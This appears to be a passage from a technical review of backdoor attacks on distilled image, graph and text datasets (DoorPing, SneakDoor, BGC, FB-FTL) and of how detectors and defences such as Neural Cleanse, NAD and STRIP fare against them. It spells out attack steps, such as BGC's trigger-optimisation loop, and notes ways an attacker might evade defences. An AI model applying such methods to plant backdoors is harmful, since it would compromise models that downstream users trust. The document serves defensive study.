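Chung and colleagues do not report how many images each detector removed, so their tests don't show why the ASR fell. Discarding a large part of the set, even at random, would lower both the ASR and the CTA. This may have happened with Spectral Signatures on GTSRB, where the CTA collapsed. The result on 500 CIFAR-10 images looks more like real detection, because the ASR fell by 68% of its value and the CTA by only 4%. Removing the same number of images at random would distinguish between the two explanations.

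Some accuracies also rose by more than removing images can easily explain. On the larger GTSRB set with relax-trigger, the CTA rose from 75.40% with no defence to 82.47% after SCAn. Training after cleaning may have differed from the undefended training in some other way, which would make small losses of accuracy on GTSRB hard to interpret. On the 500 CIFAR-10 images, the corresponding gain was only 1.4 points, so this problem is less likely to affect the main finding for Spectral Signatures.

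Neither Chung and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how the detectors affect clean distilled sets. This matters to users because most of the sets they download may be harmless. A detector that reduced the accuracy of models trained on clean sets by a third would be impractical as a routine check, even if it stopped every backdoor.

There is also little evidence about the newer attacks. The main text of the SneakDoor paper does not test the attack against any of the four detectors described above. Yang and colleagues call two other methods, RNP and PDB, "dataset-level", but RNP prunes a trained network and PDB changes how the network is trained. SneakDoor's altered images start from a class that resembles the target class, which might make them harder to separate by their features, but this would need to be tested.

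### Whether people can see the trigger

Since a user can inspect a whole distilled set, an attacker needs images that do not look suspicious. The triggered inputs later fed to the model may also have to pass inspection. These are separate requirements, and there is much less published evidence that attacks meet the first than the second.

The evidence that triggers are stealthy in the distilled images consists of sample pictures and the researchers' own judgement. Liu and colleagues call NaiveAttack's trigger indistinguishable, but this is weak evidence of stealth because the attack mostly failed. Chung and colleagues expect that inspectors would miss a trigger after distillation, but they don't present this as a finding.

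Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues (in the InkDrop paper) disagree about whether DoorPing leaves visible traces in the distilled images. Both groups knew which images were poisoned, and each had a stake in the answer.

#### Similarity measures for the triggered inputs

For the triggered photographs, the papers on SneakDoor and InkDrop report three measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel:

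PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the images. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Changing every pixel by one brightness step, out of the 255 in an ordinary image file, gives a PSNR of about 48 decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The third measure is a version of the Inception Score (IS), which uses a classifier's predictions.

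Yang and colleagues compared five attacks on STL10. SneakDoor had the highest PSNR and SSIM under every distillation algorithm, while NaiveAttack and simple-trigger had slightly better Inception Scores. Yang and colleagues also report that InkDrop did better than the earlier attacks on all three measures, but that comparison does not include SneakDoor.

The absolute values are harder to accept. The table shows the two papers' figures for the complete attacks, taken from their studies of individual components.

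| Attack | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SneakDoor | 73.2 | 0.66 |
| InkDrop | 65.0 | 0.13 |

A PSNR of 73.2 would mean a typical change of about 0.06 brightness steps per pixel. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so saving the picture would remove most of the alteration. With the usual constants in the SSIM formula, a change that small would also give an SSIM above 0.99. The published SSIM values of 0.66 and 0.13 indicate a substantial difference between the original and the altered image, so the PSNR and SSIM values cannot both be correct on their standard scales.

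A mismatch of units might explain the high PSNR values. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1 but the calculation used 255 for MAX, every PSNR would be 48 decibels too high. The corrected values would be about 25 for SneakDoor and 17 for InkDrop, with typical changes of 14 and 37 brightness steps. For comparison, blending 30% white into a medium-grey pixel changes it by 38 steps, which most people would notice. This explanation fits the low SSIM values, but it is an inference from the published numbers. The side-by-side STL10 photographs in the InkDrop paper are evidence against it, because Yang and colleagues describe them as having no apparent artifacts.

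A mistake of this kind would add the same amount to every attack's PSNR without changing their order, so SneakDoor could still be less visible than the other attacks. But the published figures are not enough to establish that people would fail to see either trigger.

The Inception Score is a doubtful measure of stealth. Yang and colleagues define it by how far the classifier's prediction for one image differs from its average prediction over all images, without any comparison between the triggered image and the original. They treat a low score as a sign of stealth because the image is less recognisable, but a triggered photograph should look like a normal one, which is recognisable. An alteration that turned every picture into the same grey noise would also get a low score.

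Neither paper uses any of the three measures to describe the distilled images. Liu and colleagues report no similarity measures for their attacks.

#### No study with human inspectors

None of these papers reports testing stealth with independent human inspectors. Researchers could easily do this by giving people clean and backdoored distilled sets in random order, telling them what kind of attack to look for, and counting how often they identified the poisoned set. An accuracy near 50% would support the claim that the trigger is invisible. A second test could use triggered photographs without the originals beside them, since an inspector would normally see only one version.

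The inspectors' experience would affect the result. Someone who has seen many clean sets from DD or DC might notice an irregularity that a newcomer would take for ordinary noise.

### Detectors made for distilled data

The detectors in these tests all come from research on ordinary datasets. Chung and colleagues end their paper by calling for better defences. Yang and colleagues recommend anomaly detection during distillation, more transparent procedures and records of where each dataset came from, but they do not propose or test a detector of their own. They cite one method, RDM-DC, that aims to make distribution matching resistant to poisoned source data. Such a method could help an honest distiller whose contributors are dishonest, but it would not help a customer whose provider is the attacker.

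A detector for distilled data would probably have to compare whole sets, because comparing images within a class fails when they all carry the trigger. A user with some trusted source data could distil it with the same algorithm and measure the distance between the average features of the new set and those of the suspect set. The user would also need to know how much clean sets from separate runs differ, and would suspect a backdoor only if the distance to the suspect set were clearly larger.

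SPECTRE's perfect scores on SVHN suggest that comparison with clean distilled images can work in some settings, provided that the trigger, and not the separate distillation run, caused the difference it found. SneakDoor would be harder to detect this way because it aims to keep the poisoned set close to a clean one. Like any attempt to verify a distillation, the comparison requires the customer to obtain source data and run the algorithm.

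## Tests of defences that examine the trained model or its inputs

Users who find nothing suspicious in a distilled set can still examine the model they train on it or the inputs they later give that model. Liu et al., Chung et al. and Yang et al. tested eleven such defences in total. Some worked better than the papers' conclusions suggest, but the clearest success required clean images, which the buyer of a distilled set may not have.

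### Searching the model for a backdoor

Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger by trying to construct one. For each class, it computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. A backdoored class should need an unusually small pattern, because the model already has a shortcut to it. The anomaly index measures how far a class's pattern size L lies from the median size:

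index = |L − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the test flags a class whose index is above 2. Suppose the median pattern covers 50 pixels and MAD is 10. A class that needs only four pixels, the size of DoorPing's trigger, has an index of 3.1. If MAD is 20, the same class has an index of 1.6 and is not flagged.

ABS sets individual neurons in the network to different activation levels and records how the class scores change. If a neuron strongly raises the score of one class whatever the image, ABS flags it as possibly compromised and tries to reconstruct a trigger that activates it.

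Neither method detected DoorPing. Liu and colleagues report that the anomaly index stayed below 2 in every setting, although it reached 1.908 on SVHN with DC and AlexNet. ABS listed no suspect neurons in any model. DoorPing optimises its trigger to excite a single neuron, but that neuron does not exist in the user's model, which may spread its response to the trigger over many neurons.

Yang and colleagues tested SneakDoor in twelve combinations of dataset and distillation algorithm. The Neural Cleanse index was between 0.95 and 1.91, below its alarm level. PIXEL, which runs a similar search with a different optimisation method, also stayed below its alarm level. Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to this attack because it searches for one pattern that works on images of every class, while SneakDoor computes a separate alteration for each image of a single class. The triggers that ABS reconstructed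 fooled the model on 14% to 35% of images in eleven combinations and on 57% in the twelfth, CIFAR-10 with DAM. Yang and colleagues call these rates uniformly low, but the 57% rate does not fit that description.

Neither comparison includes clean models, or models with an ordinary backdoor that the detectors should find. A small change to the input may be enough to move the prediction of a model trained on a few hundred images to almost any class. If so, no class would stand out, and Neural Cleanse would miss backdoors in such models whatever the attack.

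### Repairing the model with clean images

Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the suspect model further on clean images, with a second network as its teacher. For each image, NAD compares where the inner layers of the two networks respond most strongly, and adjusts the suspect model's responses to match the teacher's more closely. If the teacher has no backdoor, this should weaken the suspect model's response to the trigger.

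#### DoorPing

Liu and colleagues gave NAD 5% of the clean data and a teacher trained on the clean dataset. Afterwards, each of the sixteen models assigned every input to a single class. The CTA was 0.100 on three datasets and 0.067 on SVHN, where 6.7% of the test images show the digit zero. The ASR was 1.000 for fourteen models and 0.000 for the other two. Liu and colleagues conclude that NAD is not an effective defence against DoorPing.

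These results are weak evidence of a resilient backdoor, because a model that labels everything as the target class has an ASR of 1.000 even if the trigger has no effect on it. The fine-tuning also appears to have failed. It used 5% of CIFAR-10, which is 2,500 photographs, whereas Zhao and colleagues reached 26.0% accuracy by training a ConvNet from scratch on only 100.

An unsuitable learning rate or a numerical error could cause such a collapse. A numerical error might also explain why fourteen models ended up predicting the target class, which is first in the list, because common software returns the first class when all class scores are invalid numbers. Alternatively, the backdoor might have biased the failing models towards its target. Running the same repair on clean models would help distinguish these explanations.

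#### White patches and relax-trigger

NAD worked far better in the tests by Chung and colleagues. The table shows its effect on simple-trigger, the plain white patch, in ResNets trained on 430 distilled GTSRB images.

| White patch | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | CTA before (%) | CTA after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 10.71 | 0.40 | 37.78 | 94.05 |
| 4×4 | 18.67 | 0.29 | 39.07 | 93.75 |
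| 8×8 | 47.53 | 0.45 | 38.89 | 93.72 |
| 16×16 | 84.24 | 0.09 | 37.92 | 93.78 |
| 32×32 | 66.67 | 0.00 | 41.97 | 94.05 |

NAD removed the backdoor and more than doubled the accuracy. Chung and colleagues nevertheless report "a similar conclusion" for GTSRB to the one they reached for CIFAR-10, where they judged the defences ineffective on the set of 100 images.

Their verdict on NAD for that CIFAR-10 set is based on the opaque 32×32 trigger, whose ASR stayed at 100%. This test cannot show that a backdoor survived, because a model without one could also classify a blank white image as the target class. The smaller patches are more informative. With 500 distilled images, NAD lowered the ASR of the 2×2 patch from 25.67% to 7.32% and that of the 4×4 patch from 31.08% to 6.57%, both below the chance level of 10%. The CTA rose by about seven points with both patches.

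Relax-trigger was harder to remove. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, NAD reduced its average ASR from 42.10% to 21.67%, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.72 points. On GTSRB, Chung and colleagues report that relax-trigger kept more than 70% of its undefended ASR with 430 images and more than 50% with 2,150, or ASRs above 48% and 32%. If the optimised pattern also misleads clean models, as an adversarial example does, removing the backdoor would not bring the ASR down to chance.

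#### Whether the user would have the clean images

The distilled set alone gave about 40% accuracy on GTSRB, so more than half of the final 94% must have come from the clean images or the teacher. Chung and colleagues do not state in their experimental settings how many clean images NAD received. If they used 5% of the training set, as Liu and colleagues did, NAD would have received 1,332 of GTSRB's 26,640 training images, about three times as many as in the distilled set. For CIFAR-10, 5% would be 2,500 images, 25 times as many as in a distilled set of 100.

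A user with that many labelled images could train on them directly, so a fair test would include a model trained only on the clean images. If that model also reached 94%, using the distilled set would have added the risk of a backdoor without any benefit.

The NAD test on DoorPing assumed even more, because its teacher was trained on the clean dataset. A user who already had such a model could use it instead of the suspect one. The usual version of NAD avoids this problem by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on the same small clean set and using that copy as the teacher.

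Whether a user has clean images depends on how he obtained the distilled set. A customer who sends his own data to a distillation service still has the originals, so he can easily set aside a few thousand images. A customer who buys a finished set would have to collect and label images himself. He may have a small test set to measure CTA, but he can't fairly test the repaired model on images he used to repair it.

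An experiment could show how practical the repair is by varying the number of clean images from ten to several thousand and comparing each repaired model with one trained only on those clean images. NAD would be useful to buyers of distilled data if, for some number of clean images, it removed the backdoor and the repaired model was still clearly more accurate than the one trained only on those images.

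### Pruning the model

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay nearly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor relies on them. It then normally trains the remaining network on clean images to recover lost accuracy.

Chung and colleagues found that fine-pruning severely damaged the models. For the 4×4 patch and 100 CIFAR-10 images, the CTA fell from 23.18% to 13.11% and the ASR rose from 25.26% to 73.25%. At an accuracy so close to chance, the higher ASR may only mean that the model gave most images the target label. On the smaller GTSRB set, no fine-pruned model had an average CTA above 25.43% at any patch size. NAD raised the CTA to about 94% on the same set, so further training on similar clean images should have helped the pruned models too. The tests may have omitted this further training or kept it very short.

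Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) first raises the model's error on a small clean set, then tries to restore the accuracy, and prunes the parts of the network that do not contribute to the recovery. Yang and colleagues tested RNP and PDB, a defence that acts during training, against SneakDoor. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the CTA.

| Source data and defence | Distribution matching | DC | IDM | DAM |
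|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.989 / 0.626 | 0.996 / 0.537 | 0.975 / 0.643 | 0.979 / 0.591 |
| CIFAR-10, RNP | 0.549 / 0.233 | 0.134 / 0.387 | 0.287 / 0.442 | 0.985 / 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10, PDB | 0.138 / 0.139 | 0.000 / 0.100 | 0.419 / 0.319 | 0.030 / 0.066 |
| STL10, none | 0.973 / 0.598 | 0.998 / 0.565 | 0.979 / 0.658 | 0.992 / 0.532 |
| STL10, RNP | 0.063 / 0.279 | 0.896 / 0.396 | 0.589 / 0.489 | 0.849 / 0.496 |
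| STL10, PDB | 0.043 / 0.472 | 0.010 / 0.115 | 0.004 / 0.265 | 0.031 / 0.129 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, none | 1.000 / 0.503 | 1.000 / 0.432 | 1.000 / 0.517 | 1.000 / 0.482 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, RNP | 0.060 / 0.270 | 0.020 / 0.245 | 0.920 / 0.345 | 0.760 / 0.332 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PDB | 0.000 / 0.103 | 0.000 / 0.057 | 0.160 / 0.080 | 0.000 / 0.054 |

RNP left the ASR above 0.8 in four of the twelve combinations, so Yang and colleagues overstate its success when they write that both defences suppress the ASR but greatly reduce accuracy. RNP did best on CIFAR-10 with DC, where it lowered the ASR to 0.134 and the CTA fell by 15 points.

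### Changing how the model learns

PDB (proactive defensive backdoor) gives the model a second backdoor that the defender controls. During training, the defender adds a defensive trigger to some images and changes their labels according to a fixed rule. The defender later adds the same trigger to every input and reverses the rule to recover the true label. The defensive trigger is supposed to override the attacker's.

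PDB usually left SneakDoor with a low ASR, but most of the models were too inaccurate to be useful. The CTA was below 0.32 in eleven of the twelve combinations, and on CIFAR-10 it was close to or below chance for three of the four algorithms. A few hundred distilled images may be too few to teach both the ordinary task and the defender's altered labels. The exception was STL10 with distribution matching, where the ASR fell to 0.043 and the CTA fell from 0.598 to 0.472, a loss that someone who cared more about security than accuracy might accept.

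Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on networks often learning a trigger faster than the ordinary task. Early in training, ABL sets aside the small share of images with the lowest error, and it later trains the model to stop associating those images with their labels. It needs no clean data, which would suit a buyer of distilled data. But it assumes the poisoned images are a distinct minority, and distillation can spread the trigger's influence over a whole class.

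ABL gave mixed results in Chung and colleagues' tests. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the ASR of the 4×4 patch from 31.08% to 5.81%, while the CTA fell from 29.72% to 24.25%. On the smaller GTSRB set, it lowered the ASR of the 8×8 patch from 47.53% to 11.37% but reduced accuracy by 13 points. But against relax-trigger with 100 CIFAR-10 images, the ASR rose from 42.10% to 73.30% and the CTA fell from 26.28% to 14.03%.

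### Screening inputs with STRIP

In its original form, STRIP screens the inputs of the trained model instead of the training images. It measures the entropy of the model's predictions for blends of the input with several clean images:

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, and ten equally likely classes give 3.32. A low entropy is suspicious, and the user sets the alarm threshold from the entropies of clean inputs, which need no labels.

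Liu and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, blending each with ten others. It missed at most 2.4% of DoorPing's triggered images in thirteen of the sixteen settings and 11% in another. It wrongly rejected at most 2.3% of the clean images. It missed every triggered image in the remaining two settings, both with DC on Fashion-MNIST. Liu and colleagues call STRIP's detection good but don't discuss these two failures. They then found weaker triggers that it missed more often.

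The main results do not support the general claim that DoorPing can evade the defences tested. In most settings, STRIP would have blocked nearly all inputs carrying the original triggers, though it would also have rejected some clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 carried a trigger, a false rejection rate of 1.3% would mean that STRIP rejected about 130 clean inputs for each triggered one.

STRIP was less effective against Chung and colleagues' triggers. On the smaller GTSRB set, it reduced the ASR of the 16×16 patch from 84.24% to 50.69%, but that of the 8×8 patch only from 47.53% to 42.69%. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, it reduced relax-trigger's ASR from 42.10% to 35.96%. These triggers affected the ResNets' predictions less strongly than DoorPing affected those of its models, so blending a triggered image with others was more likely to change the prediction, as it does for a normal image.

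STRIP's threshold seems to explain the loss of accuracy that Chung and colleagues also criticise. The CTA fell by 9.8% to 10.5% of its original value for four of the five patches on the smaller GTSRB set, and by 9.3% for relax-trigger with 100 CIFAR-10 images. A threshold that rejects one clean input in ten would produce this pattern if the test counted each rejection as an error. The model itself would be unchanged, and the user could choose a less strict threshold.

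### Cleaning inputs with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild clean images from copies with added random noise. Liu and colleagues passed every test image through one, reasoning that it might remove a trigger as if it were noise. The table shows the results for DoorPing under DC.

| Source data and network | ASR before | ASR after | CTA before | CTA after |
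|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.751 | 0.679 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.734 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 1.000 | 0.013 | 0.364 | 0.344 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.308 | 0.287 |
| STL10, AlexNet | 0.811 | 0.000 | 0.317 | 0.297 |
| STL10, ConvNet | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.262 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 0.693 | 0.028 | 0.419 | 0.261 |
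| SVHN, ConvNet | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.203 | 0.153 |

With the denoising autoencoder, the trigger almost stopped working in seven of the eight settings, and in three of those the CTA fell by only about two points. Liu and colleagues emphasise the loss of accuracy, which was much larger under DD, at between 9 and 37 points. As an example, they give a CTA of 0.191 after cleaning for DD with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but that figure appears in their table for a different autoencoder. The table for the denoising autoencoder lists 0.264, which is still far below the undefended 0.635.

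An ASR near zero can also be a sign of a problem, because it is below the 0.10 that a perfect clean model would score on CIFAR-10. If Liu and colleagues again put the trigger on the whole test set, an ASR of 0.013 means the model failed to recognise most real planes after cleaning. The autoencoder had a similar effect on NaiveAttack with DC and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, where the ASR fell from 0.133 to 0.000 even though the attack had left no working backdoor. With DD and ConvNet on the same dataset, the ASR rose from 0.105 to 0.320.

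Cleaning therefore seems to change how often the model predicts the target class, whether or not there is a backdoor. A model that never predicted "plane" would lose only a few points of CTA, because only a tenth of the test images are planes. The attacker still loses control of the output in the DC settings where the ASR fell to almost zero, but the user should check accuracy on each class before relying on the cleaned inputs.

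The de-trigger autoencoder learns to turn triggered images back into clean ones, so the defender must already know the trigger's pattern and position. A defender with that knowledge could cover the four pixels instead. Despite this advantage, the de-trigger autoencoder did worse than the denoising version on CIFAR-10 with DC and AlexNet, where its ASR was 0.282 and its CTA was 0.202.

### Requirements and results of each defence

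| Defence | What it needs | Result by attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The model and clean images | DoorPing and SneakDoor: no alarm |
| ABS | The model and a few clean images | DoorPing: no suspect neurons. SneakDoor: reconstructed triggers worked on 14% to 57% of images |
| PIXEL | The model and clean images | SneakDoor: no alarm |
| NAD | Labelled clean images and a teacher network | DoorPing: fine-tuning failed. White patches: ASR near 0 on the smaller GTSRB set. Relax-trigger: ASR about halved with 100 CIFAR-10 images, over half of it left on GTSRB |
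| Fine-pruning | Clean images, with labels for further training | White patches and relax-trigger: large loss of accuracy |
| RNP | A small set of labelled clean images | SneakDoor: ASR between 0.02 and 0.99, with lower CTA throughout |
| PDB | Control of training and of every input | SneakDoor: ASR at most 0.42, but most models nearly useless |
| ABL | Control of training, no clean images | White patches: mixed. Relax-trigger: ASR rose with 100 CIFAR-10 images |
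| STRIP | Clean images without labels | DoorPing: caught over 97% of triggered images in 13 of 16 settings and none in two. White patches and relax-trigger: mostly modest reductions in ASR |
| Denoising autoencoder | Clean images without labels | DoorPing: ASR below 0.03 in seven of eight DC settings; large loss of accuracy under DD |
| De-trigger autoencoder | Clean images and the trigger itself | DoorPing: lower ASR, with a large loss of accuracy |

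## Evidence from graphs, federated training and real use

Most experiments on backdoors in distilled data used small images. The strongest evidence outside that setting comes from graphs, where an attack called BGC had an attack success rate above 95% on four standard datasets. There is less evidence on federated training and text, and the attackers in these studies are hypothetical.

### Condensing a graph

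A graph is a set of records, called nodes, with links between them. In a network of scientific papers, for example, each node is a paper, its features are the words it contains, and the links are citations. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts a node's label, such as the paper's subject, from the features of the node and its neighbours.

Graph condensation replaces a large graph with a small synthetic one, so that a GNN trained on the small graph performs nearly as well as one trained on the original. GCond, a common method, matches gradients as DC does. *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCond reduced the 153,932 training nodes of a Reddit graph to 154 and kept 95.3% of the original test performance.

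### How BGC works

Wu and colleagues developed BGC, which Liu and Du describe as the first backdoor attack on graph condensation. Its trigger is a group of four new nodes that the attacker attaches to an existing one. In a social network, these could be four fake accounts connected to a real one. The attacker is a provider who holds the source graph and runs the condensation, but does not know which GNN the customer will train.

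The attacker first chooses which source nodes to poison. Each round of condensation then has four steps.

1. He trains a surrogate GNN for a few steps on the current condensed graph.
2. He adjusts a second network, the trigger generator, so that the surrogate assigns nodes with triggers to the target class.
3. He attaches the new triggers to the chosen source nodes and gives those nodes the target label.
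4. He updates the condensed graph to match the gradients of the poisoned source graph.

BGC's loop resembles DoorPing's. However, DoorPing uses one patch for all images and optimises it to excite a neuron, while BGC generates a separate trigger for each node and optimises directly for the target class.

The published rule for choosing nodes contradicts its stated purpose. Wu and colleagues group the nodes of each class into clusters and give each node the score

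m = distance from the cluster's centre + λ × number of links

The attack is meant to select nodes near the centre, which influence the condensed graph most, and to avoid nodes with many links, because a false label on such a node affects many neighbours. Suitable nodes therefore have low scores, but the paper selects those with the highest, which may be only a slip in the text. In a test on the Flickr graph, the selected nodes gave a higher ASR and CTA than randomly chosen ones.

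### Results on four graphs

Wu and colleagues tested BGC on the graphs Cora, Citeseer, Flickr and Reddit, with four condensation methods and three sizes of condensed graph. They ran each setting three times. The table shows the averages for GCond at the smallest size.

| Graph | Condensed size | CTA, clean (%) | CTA, backdoored (%) | ASR, clean (%) | ASR, backdoored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
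| Cora | 1.30% | 81.33 | 81.23 | 11.23 | 100.00 |
| Citeseer | 0.90% | 71.43 | 71.57 | 16.65 | 100.00 |
| Flickr | 0.10% | 46.85 | 46.54 | 2.18 | 99.83 |
| Reddit | 0.05% | 88.86 | 88.50 | 0.45 | 99.84 |

In all 45 settings that fit in memory, the ASR was at least 95.5% and the CTA fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The clean models' ASR never exceeded 18%, which shows that BGC's triggers depend on the poisoning rather than working on any GNN.

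One of the four condensation methods, GC-SNTK, uses kernel ridge regression with a neural tangent kernel for graphs, much as KIP does for images. BGC's ASR with GC-SNTK was at least 98.1% on Cora, Citeseer and Flickr. GC-SNTK ran out of memory on Reddit.

The Reddit and Flickr results are the most informative about compression. Wu and colleagues poisoned 180 Reddit nodes and 80 Flickr nodes, less than 0.2% of the training nodes in each case, whereas image experiments usually poison 1%. The smallest condensed Reddit graph had about 77 nodes, fewer than the 180 poisoned nodes in the original graph.

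Citeseer is a weaker test because its largest condensed version has as many nodes as the original had training examples. Only 120 of Citeseer's 3,327 nodes are training nodes, and the condensed versions contain 0.9% to 3.6% of all nodes, or about 30 to 120.

Wu and colleagues also adapted DoorPing to graphs by learning one trigger for all nodes. The adapted attack worked in some settings but could lower accuracy sharply. On the smallest Citeseer graph, with the GCond-X method, its CTA was 55.5%, compared with 73.8% for a clean model and 73.0% for BGC. With GC-SNTK, its ASR stayed below 89%. The strategy of updating a trigger during distillation therefore worked better on graphs than DoorPing's particular trigger did.

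#### Customers who train other networks

Wu and colleagues trained six kinds of network on graphs condensed with GCond. The ASR was 100% for all six on Cora and Citeseer, and the lowest value on any graph was 88.6%. Accuracy was less stable. On Citeseer, APPNP's CTA was 71.3% after training on the clean condensed graph but 47.7% after training on the poisoned one.

One of the six results, the one for the MLP, is hard to explain. An MLP normally classifies each node from that node's own features and ignores links. Attaching four nodes to a target should therefore leave the MLP's prediction unchanged, yet the reported ASR was between 95% and 100%. The MLP's clean accuracy on Reddit was 43.7%, against 76% to 91% for the other networks, which suggests that it did ignore the links. The test may also have changed the target nodes' own features, or measured something other than the stated attack.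 Until Wu and colleagues explain this result, the other figures for transfer between networks also warrant some caution.

#### Two defences

The Prune defense removes links between dissimilar nodes, on the assumption that a trigger's nodes differ from the node the attacker attached them to. Wu and colleagues removed the 20% of links whose nodes were least similar. Randsmooth makes several predictions from random parts of the graph and combines them by vote.

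Neither defence stopped BGC. The ASR stayed between 65% and 99% after Prune, and between 81% and almost 100% after Randsmooth. Wu and colleagues argue that Prune fails because condensation spreads the trigger's influence over the synthetic nodes, leaving no explicit trigger in the condensed graph. Detectors that search for outliers among distilled images face the same difficulty.

They also write that Prune often reduces accuracy more than it reduces the ASR. This is true for GCond but not for GCond-X, where the ASR fell by a larger proportion than accuracy in ten of twelve settings. On Flickr at the middle size, Prune lowered the ASR from 99.6% to 70.1% and the CTA by only 1.2 points.

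GCond-X trains the GNN without the condensed graph's links, so removing links from that graph should have made no difference to the results. Wu and colleagues may also have pruned the test graph, where the triggers are still attached to real nodes. If so, Prune worked partly by screening inputs, and a defence designed for that purpose might do better.

BGC requires the attacker to have substantial access. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls only some nodes might produce triggers that work poorly on the rest. An attacker who cannot see the condensation algorithm could not update the triggers during condensation and would need a fixed trigger that survives it.

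### Federated training

In federated training, several parties, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own records and sends model updates to a central server, which combines them. Liu and colleagues considered their attacks unsuitable for this setting because DD and DC restart the model in every round, while federated training keeps improving the same one. Later work has combined distillation and federated training in two very different ways.

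#### Distillation as the target

Clients can jointly produce a distilled set instead of a model. *Secure Federated Dataset Distillation* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, SFDD, for users such as hospitals that cannot share patient images. The server first sends random synthetic images to the clients. Each client uses DC to improve the images on its own data, and the server combines the results and repeats the process. The networks can restart each round because the synthetic images retain the progress, so Liu and colleagues' objection does not apply.

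Federation reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests. With five clients and ten images per class, a network trained on the shared CIFAR-10 set reached 43.65% accuracy, compared with 44.29% for ordinary DC.

Arazzi and colleagues then let an attacker run DoorPing on just under half of the clients. With three clients, the ASR stayed close to 100%, but it fell as the number of clients rose to five and then ten, especially on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They conclude that the system is robust if enough clients take part, because each malicious client then has less influence.

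That explanation does not fit the experiment well. Under the experiment's rule, the attacker controls (z − 1)/2 of z clients, rounded down, or one of three, two of five and four of ten. The attacker's share rises from 33% to 40% while the ASR falls. The ASR may have fallen because the malicious clients optimised their triggers separately and the triggers interfered with one another. If so, an attacker might restore the backdoor by giving all the malicious clients the same trigger. A test with coordinated clients would show how much protection the larger group provides.

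Arazzi and colleagues note that federated systems typically have tens or hundreds of clients, but a joint project between a few hospitals might have only three. As future work, they suggest adapting methods that filter out unusual model updates to filter synthetic images instead. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 conference paper on adaptive backdoor attacks against distillation for federated learning, so such a system may face attacks other than DoorPing.

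#### Distillation as the attacker's tool

*Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) presents FB-FTL, an attack on a federated system that does not produce a distilled set. The server trains a network on public data and freezes the layers that extract features. The clients then train only the final classification layers on their private data. Ordinary triggers fail because the frozen layers cannot learn to recognise them.

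The attacker therefore builds a trigger from features that the network already knows. He uses Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, and replaces those parts with an adjustable pattern. He then changes the pattern to reduce

L = 1 − cos(g_B, g_T)

where g_B is the gradient from images with the trigger under the target label, and g_T is the gradient from real images of the target class. The loss is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. DC uses the same principle to compute synthetic images, but here it produces only the trigger. The results do not show whether a backdoor can survive distillation.

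With one malicious client in ten, the ASR was 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and between 68.5% and 76.6% on three other image datasets. Three simple fixed triggers stayed below 5%. The trigger's position mattered greatly. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a pattern optimised the same way but placed in a corner had an ASR of only 32.3%.

Much of FB-FTL's success may come from its trigger hiding the original object and displaying features of another class, rather than from the poisoning. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 60% with one malicious client in a hundred, and it fell by only about 5% on average over ten more rounds of training after the attacker left. A trigger that needed little or no poisoning would produce the same pattern. The main comparison does not report the ASR for an unpoisoned model, which would show how much of the effect comes from the trigger alone.

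### Distilled text

Text is harder to distil than images because an algorithm can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps but cannot gradually change one word into another. One method, DwAL, avoids the problem by optimising the numerical vectors that represent words inside a language model. Another, DiLM, trains a language model to write synthetic examples as ordinary text. The difference affects security because a user can read DiLM's sentences but not DwAL's vectors.

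*Backdoor Attack Against Dataset Distillation in Natural Language Processing* introduces BAMDD-NLP, an attack on distilled text, and covers both methods. It reports strong attack performance in a range of settings and concludes that three defences were ineffective. Similar conclusions about attacks on images were sometimes too broad, so the ASR and accuracy in each setting are better evidence than the paper's overall conclusions. Yang and colleagues cite two further studies of backdoors in distilled text, one on text classification.

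FB-FTL also worked on text, though the text was not distilled. The attacker replaced the most influential words in a passage with words chosen to suggest the target class. The ASR was 93.4% on a dataset with six emotion labels and 71.4% on IMDB film reviews. IMDB has only two classes, so a model that guessed at random would already reach 50%.

### Use outside the laboratory

The attack papers mostly base their arguments on hypothetical services, such as Liu and colleagues' malicious distillation provider. Wu and colleagues expect graph condensation to become a service and mention Scale AI as an example of a data provider, but they do not describe any graph-condensation service from the company.

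The most concrete proposed use is in medicine. In their SFDD paper, Arazzi and colleagues cite research in which distilled sets reduce the cost and privacy risk of sharing medical images. This shows that researchers consider the idea feasible, but it does not establish that hospitals rely on such sets. Federated training is already in use. Google and the payment network SWIFT, for example, have used it to train fraud detection models across banks, according to Arazzi and colleagues' FB-FTL paper. In that kind of system, however, participants exchange model updates instead of distilled data.

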